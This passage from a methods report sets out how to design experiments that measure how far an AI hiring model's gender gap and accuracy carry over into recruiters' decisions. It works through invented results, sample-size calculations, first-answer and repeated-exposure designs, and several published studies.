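All four models recommend 20% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. If half the applicants are qualified, the weaker models are right 75% of the time and the stronger ones 82.5%, whether or not they have a gap. In the loan experiment by Luong and colleagues, by contrast, the mistakes that created the gap also lowered the AI's accuracy. In the four-model design, the gap leaves accuracy unchanged only if there are as many qualified women as qualified men. If only 30% of the qualified applicants were women, the weaker biased model would recommend 74% of qualified people instead of 70%.

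Each kind of transfer is now a slope, the change in people's decisions divided by the change in the model. The accuracy slope compares the average true positive rate with the stronger and weaker models:

accuracy slope = (80 − 75) ÷ (85 − 70) = 0.33

The bias slope compares the average gap with the biased and unbiased models. People's gaps were −12 and −14 points with the biased models and −2 with each of the others, so

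bias slope = (−13 − (−2)) ÷ (−20 − 0) = 0.55

In these invented results, people took on 55% of the model's gap and 33% of its improvement, so the bias slope is 0.22 higher than the accuracy slope. The strong version of the claim about bias predicts a positive difference, and the researcher should test that difference directly. The design also shows whether people take on more of the bias when the model is better. The gap in people's decisions grew by 10 points with the weaker model and by 12 with the stronger one, giving bias slopes of 0.5 and 0.6.

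Both slopes use only qualified applicants, which avoids comparing people's responses to two different kinds of case. The researcher should still report overall accuracy, because people who trust the stronger model more may also accept more of its mistaken recommendations and so lose some of its benefit among unqualified applicants.

Two further groups of recruiters make the results easier to interpret. One group sees no advice and provides the human-only rates for the mixing benchmark. The other sees advice from a model that recommends half of all applicants at random. This advice contains no information and no gap, so the group shows how far people follow advice regardless of its content. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, participants followed random advice about as readily as advice from the neural network.

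The researcher must also decide which qualified women the biased models miss. If most of them have career breaks, recruiters may learn the pattern, and the experiment will measure the effect of that systematic error as well as the effect of the gap in miss rates between women and men. Choosing the missed women at random, from both easy and hard applications, separates the two effects. Even then, the stronger biased model's bias might be easier to notice for a recruiter who pays attention to mistakes, because it misses qualified women at five times the rate of qualified men (25% against 5%), while the weaker one misses them at twice the rate (40% against 20%). The stronger models also recommend more applicants overall (52.5% against 45%). Lowering their false positive rate would fix this, but would change how people treat unqualified applicants.

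A gap in people's decisions could also come from real differences between the women and men in the sample. To rule this out, Daish and colleagues drew criminal records evenly from each group in a well-known American dataset, then made four versions of every record, for a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman, all with the same outcome. They gave each version a name and an age drawn at random from people of that race and sex, and a matching photograph. Differences between the groups in how participants judged these records could then come only from the participants or from chance. The drawback is that a random age doesn't help predict reoffending, although someone reading the profile may reasonably think it does.

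### How many decisions it takes

Gaps are expensive to measure. Suppose people select about 75% of qualified applicants, and write *p* for that rate and *n* for the number of qualified applicants of each sex judged under each model. The difference between two models' gaps involves four separate rates, each with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a researcher needs

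*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 2,350

That means 9,400 decisions about qualified people for two models, and another 9,400 about unqualified people if half the applicants are unqualified. At a selection rate of 50%, *n* would be about 3,140.

With 2,350 qualified applicants of each sex for each of the four models, the standard error is about 0.06 for the bias slope and 0.04 for the accuracy slope. The standard error of the difference between the slopes is 0.076, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.21, which is roughly the difference in the invented results. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take more than 10,000 qualified applicants of each sex for each model.

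These figures assume that every decision is independent. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) warns against counting repeated observations of one person as if they came from different people, because it makes weak evidence look significant. If each recruiter judges 25 qualified women and 25 qualified men, 2,350 of each requires 94 recruiters per model. But the gap between women and men also differs from one recruiter to another. If the standard deviation of that gap across recruiters is 10 points, the variance of the average gap is about two-thirds higher than the simple formula implies, and the experiment needs 157 recruiters per model.

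The simple formula can understate the variance of the accuracy slope even more. A strict recruiter selects fewer men and fewer women, so strictness mostly cancels out of the gap between the sexes but still affects the average selection rate. If recruiters' average selection rates also vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance of the accuracy slope is more than three and a half times what the simple formula gives.

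Few experiments are this large. In a review of 274 trials, Wang and Baiocchi found a median of 89 decision-makers and 28 decisions each. If half the cases in a trial of that size were qualified and half of those were women, each of two conditions would have just over 300 decisions about qualified women and the same number about qualified men. Even if all the decisions were independent, the trial could reliably detect a difference between conditions in the gap between women and men only if that difference were about 14 percentage points or more.

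### Randomising single recommendations

A cheaper experiment changes the advice on one application at a time. Half the recruiters see a recommendation to interview a particular woman, and the other half see her application without one. The difference in how often they select her is the effect of the recommendation. Comparing decisions on the same application removes the distortion that arises when a model tends to be right on cases that people find easy.

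An experiment in which the researcher reverses the recommendation on every case needs far fewer decisions than the crossed design. With 1,000 decisions about qualified people, the standard error of average responsiveness is about 0.03. In the crossed design, the standard error of the bias slope is twice as large even with 18,800 such decisions, because the weaker biased model gives different advice from its unbiased counterpart on only one qualified woman in ten.

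An experiment that uses one set of advice measures only how people respond to that advice. If a coin flip decides every recommendation, the advice is right half the time, and people who notice may stop following it. The experiment also cannot show whether people would respond differently to a model with a larger gap, which is part of the strong version of the claim about bias.

The two designs work well together. Within each group of recruiters in the crossed design, the researcher can choose separately for each recruiter which qualified applicants the model misses, so every group contains its own experiment on single recommendations. Suppose that, in the invented results, this shows a responsiveness of 0.5 for both sexes under all four models. A 20-point gap in the advice should then add 10 points to the gap in recruiters' decisions. That gap grew by 10 points with the weaker model and 12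 with the stronger one, so the extra two points must come from a change in how willing recruiters are to select women or men regardless of the advice.

By the same calculation, the average true positive rate should rise by 7.5 points when the model improves by 15 points. The rise in the table is only 5 points, so recruiters with the stronger models must have become less willing to select qualified people when given the same advice, a change that neither experiment could show alone.

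Real models overlook some kinds of people more often than others. If an employer's model mostly overlooks women whose applications are hard to judge, the researcher should measure how much the model's recommendations change human decisions, separately for easy and hard applications, then weight each result by the share of the model's gender gap that arises in that group.

### Asking for a first answer

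When researchers record each recruiter's answer before showing the advice, they can compare it with the same recruiter's final answer, so differences in strictness between recruiters matter less. The comparison also shows who changed their mind and whether they were right to.

But committing to an answer can change how people use advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image. The others made a provisional diagnosis first and rarely revised it. This second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its findings from the start were only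 marginally more accurate than the others, because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

With so few radiologists, the size of the effect is uncertain, and earlier experiments disagree. Fogliato and colleagues describe three of them. Green and Chen found that giving a first answer slightly improved people's predictions, another experiment found no difference, and a third found that it made people less likely to accept wrong advice. If giving a first answer does make people more stubborn, an experiment that asks for one will underestimate how much both bias and accuracy pass into decisions in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start.

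Researchers cannot tell whether people relied on advice that matched their first answer, as von Felten and colleagues point out. Suppose a recruiter would initially select 70% of qualified people of either sex, and accepts opposing advice 34% of the time when it is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong. With the weaker biased model, and if the recruiter and model err independently, the recruiter will switch in about 25% of disagreements about qualified women and 29% of those about qualified men. The recruiter treats both sexes alike, but the advice is wrong in a larger share of the disagreements about women. Researchers comparing groups should therefore measure switching separately for right and wrong advice.

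Participants' first answers can also become biased by the model, as they did in the face experiment, so a separate group that never sees advice is a safer comparison.

### One model per person or several

The crossed design gives each recruiter one model. A researcher could instead show every recruiter all four models in turn, so that each recruiter's strictness affects all four equally and cancels out when the models are compared. The estimate of the accuracy slope would improve most, and the study would need fewer recruiters.

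When each person uses several models, bias learned from one can carry over to the next and make the two look more similar than they are. This could have happened in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots. Varying the order of the models spreads such effects evenly over them but does not remove them. People who use several models can also compare them, and may guess that the experiment is about bias. Comparing people only on the first model they used avoids both problems, but loses the advantage of needing fewer participants.

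Assigning each person to one model is better when effects may carry over from one model to the next or when trust changes slowly. Varying individual recommendations within a person is less risky, as long as everyone sees advice of the same overall quality.

### A significant gap beside a nonsignificant one

Even a well-designed experiment can lead to unsound conclusions if researchers test each model's gap separately and then use those results to infer whether the gaps differ, as Peng and colleagues did. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this kind of inference very common but incorrect.

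*Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, an article on teaching statistics, gives an invented example of two drugs tested on mice. Drug A increases the time mice can stay on a rotating rod by 25 seconds, with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.012). Drug B increases it by 10 seconds, with the same standard error (p = 0.32). The first effect is statistically significant and the second is not. But the difference between the two effects is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. If the drugs were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

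The problem also affects results much further from the 5% line. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, compares p = 0.005, which most people consider very strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which almost everyone dismisses. If two identical experiments produced these values, their results would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

When comparing how two models affect the gap between groups, the right test is the difference between the gaps under each model, with its own confidence interval. Each gap is a difference between two rates, so the sample size above rests on four rates. The interval also matters when the result is null, because an interval from −3 to 11 points doesn't show that the two models have the same effect on the gap in people's decisions.

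### When accuracy stays the same but the threshold moves

An experiment that measures only accuracy may miss a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller looked for such changes with signal detection theory. They calculated two numbers from each person's hit rate *H*, which is the true positive rate, and false alarm rate *F*, which is the false positive rate:

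sensitivity *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Here *Z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person with a lower threshold says yes more readily.

Benk and Miller asked 290 people to decide whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading clues. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had tools for examining the evidence but no recommendation.

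Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But the threshold was significantly lower with recommendations than without AI, by 0.19 when they came alone, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. With the tools but no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference.

A shift of 0.2 in the decision threshold can matter a great deal for fairness. A recruiter with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.2 selects about 71% of qualified applicants and 17% of unqualified ones. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises these rates to 77% and 23%, while accuracy stays at about 77%. If advice lowered the threshold only for men, it would create a six-point gap in true positive rates that would not show up in any measure of accuracy. Benk and Miller did not compare social groups, so it is unknown whether advice does this.

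They conclude that recommendations make people accept weaker evidence, while tools without a recommendation leave the standard of evidence unchanged. The claim about the tools depends on comparing a significant result with a nonsignificant one. The thresholds of people who saw only recommendations and people who had only the tools differ by 0.10, with a standard error of roughly 0.06, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence is much stronger for recommendations with explanations, where the difference from the tools alone is 0.25. There was also no detectable difference in thresholds between people who knew more about such puzzles and other people, but this is another null result, and most of the more knowledgeable participants were not experts in anything resembling hiring or forensic work.

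People's measured threshold for saying yes can fall even when they need as much evidence as before. If an AI says yes more often than they do, copying its answer in some cases is enough to lower the measured threshold.

Studies that use the crossed design should also record decisions about unqualified applicants. If men have both a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate, people are applying a lower threshold to them. If only the true positive rate is higher, people are also better at recognising qualified men. The biased models in the table create the second kind of gap, because they recommend 20% of unqualified applicants of either sex. To make the gap come only from the threshold, a researcher could use a model that recommends 60% of qualified and 13% of unqualified women, and 80% of qualified and 29% of unqualified men. Its sensitivity would be 1.4 for both sexes.

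### Following too much, or following in the wrong cases

A slope shows how much of a model's accuracy carries over into people's decisions, but not why the rest is lost. People may follow the model too often or too rarely, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best use of it.

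An invented example shows how their measure works. A recruiter and a model disagree about 100 applicants. The model is right on 90% of the 50 short applications and 30% of the 50 long ones, and the recruiter is right on the rest. The recruiter follows the model on 40 of the short applications and 30 of the long ones.

| Way of deciding | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always following the better adviser, here the model | 60 |
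| Following the model on short applications only | 80 |
| Following it 70 times, in the best 70 cases | 72 |
| The actual recruiter, who also follows it 70 times | 60 |

The first row is the baseline and the second is the best possible result, so good judgement about when to follow the model is worth 20 correct decisions. The recruiter gains none of them. Following the model 70 times instead of 50 costs 8 decisions, even with the best choice of cases. This is the reliance loss, 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. Following it in the wrong cases costs another 12, a discrimination loss of 0.6. ("Discrimination" here means telling cases apart, not treating groups unfairly.)

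Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI together can outperform either alone. In another, people answered questions from a law school admission test. They followed the AI more than they should have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which advising them to trust the AI less would not have addressed.

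The remaining experiment, on predicting rearrest, tested the effect of having people answer before they saw the AI's prediction. The original researchers found no clear difference in performance. On the new measure, people who answered first relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at telling when its prediction was better than their own.

The measure is based on correct decisions, not on gaps between women and men, but a researcher could calculate both losses separately for each group. A larger discrimination loss for women would mean that people are worse at spotting the model's mistakes about women than about men, even if they follow the model equally often for both.

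This method requires the researcher to know what each person would have decided alone, usually from a first answer, which has its own drawbacks. The performance of an ideal decision-maker is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation that treats each case as unique can simply match each one to its right answer. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on that performance in this way and a lower limit from groups of similar cases.

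### People who change during the experiment

The calculations so far assume that people respond to advice in a fixed way, but their responses may depend on the experiment itself. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways this could happen. People may respond more to advice the more often they see it, respond less when it flags too many cases for them to act on, and lose trust as they see it make mistakes.

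The first mechanism would make any trial that gives each person advice on only some cases understate the effect of full use. The Wisconsin trial of pretrial risk scores had this design, since the judge saw a score in every second case. Suppose a recruiter's responsiveness to advice is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of applications that come with advice. In a trial with advice on half of the applications, responsiveness is 0.4, and a 20-point gap in the advice adds 8 points to the gap in the recruiter's decisions. Once the employer provides advice on every application, responsiveness rises to 0.6, and the same gap in the advice adds 12 points. The second mechanism works in the opposite direction, so it would make the trial overstate the effect of full use.

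Raji and Liu propose randomising decision-makers as well as cases, so that some see advice on all their cases and others on none. They used the Wisconsin data to simulate several judges who followed assumed rules. Changing how the cases with advice were divided among these judges changed the estimated effect of the score up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Although the judges' behaviour was assumed rather than observed, the results show that a design fault can affect groups unequally and so could be mistaken for a change in the gap between them.

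They also doubt that the original researchers' test could have detected such influence between cases. The test rearranges which cases had the score but keeps the share that had it the same, so it would not detect a habit that a judge had formed based on that share.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects of repeated exposure. They define these effects for decision outcomes, but the same subtractions work for a gap. For example, suppose the earlier recruiters start with no gap, copy on half of all cases a model that has a gap of −10 points, and gradually adopt 40% of its bias as their own. After some months, the gaps would be as follows.

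| Recruiters | Gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Have never had the model | 0 |
| Have it now for the first time | −5 |
| Have had it throughout | −7 |
| Had it until now and have just lost it | −4 |

The global effect, −7, compares people who have always had the model with people who have never had it. The immediate effect, −5, compares people who have the model for the first time with people who have never had it. The habituation effect, −2, is the difference between long use and first use, so the immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. The skilling effect, −4, which this report calls carry-over, compares people who have just lost the model with people who have never had it.

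Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered design, which they call a stepped double wedge, because measuring all four requires having all four kinds of people at the same time. Some people have the model throughout, some never have it, some start without it and receive it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. Researchers randomly assign people to these patterns. Comparing people at the same time also keeps researchers from mistaking the effects of practice, or of a change in the applicants, for an effect of the model.

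Switching advice on and off from case to case can give a quite different estimate of its effect than providing it on every case. In one model, people agree with an algorithm more the longer they use it. Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and seeing its advice makes people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it at first and 30 points more likely after long use. Long-term use on every case would then raise accuracy by 18 points. A long trial that gave advice on a random half of the cases would find a gain of only 12 points, because participants would never become fully used to the algorithm.

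The staggered design needs many decision-makers because each comparison uses only some of them. In simulations where agreement grew strongly, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more reliably than randomising each decision did. It needed at least about 3,700 when agreement grew weakly. Trials that randomise each decision have a median of fewer than 30 decision-makers.

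This may be one reason why only 51 of the trials in the review dealt with changing behaviour, although people in every trial used the advice more than once. Only two trials used a stepped design of any kind. An AI tool searched for the trials and extracted the details, and one of the researchers then checked them and corrected the entry on repeated exposure for 36 trials. The exact count may therefore be slightly off, but there is clearly a shortage.

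Combining the full staggered design with the four models would be impractical for most researchers. Five periods give nine patterns that include advice, so four models and a no-advice group would need 37 groups. A smaller version would give each advised recruiter one model for most of the experiment, then remove it for the last block of applications. Comparing that block with the same block in the no-advice group would measure the carry-over from each model without requiring more recruiters.
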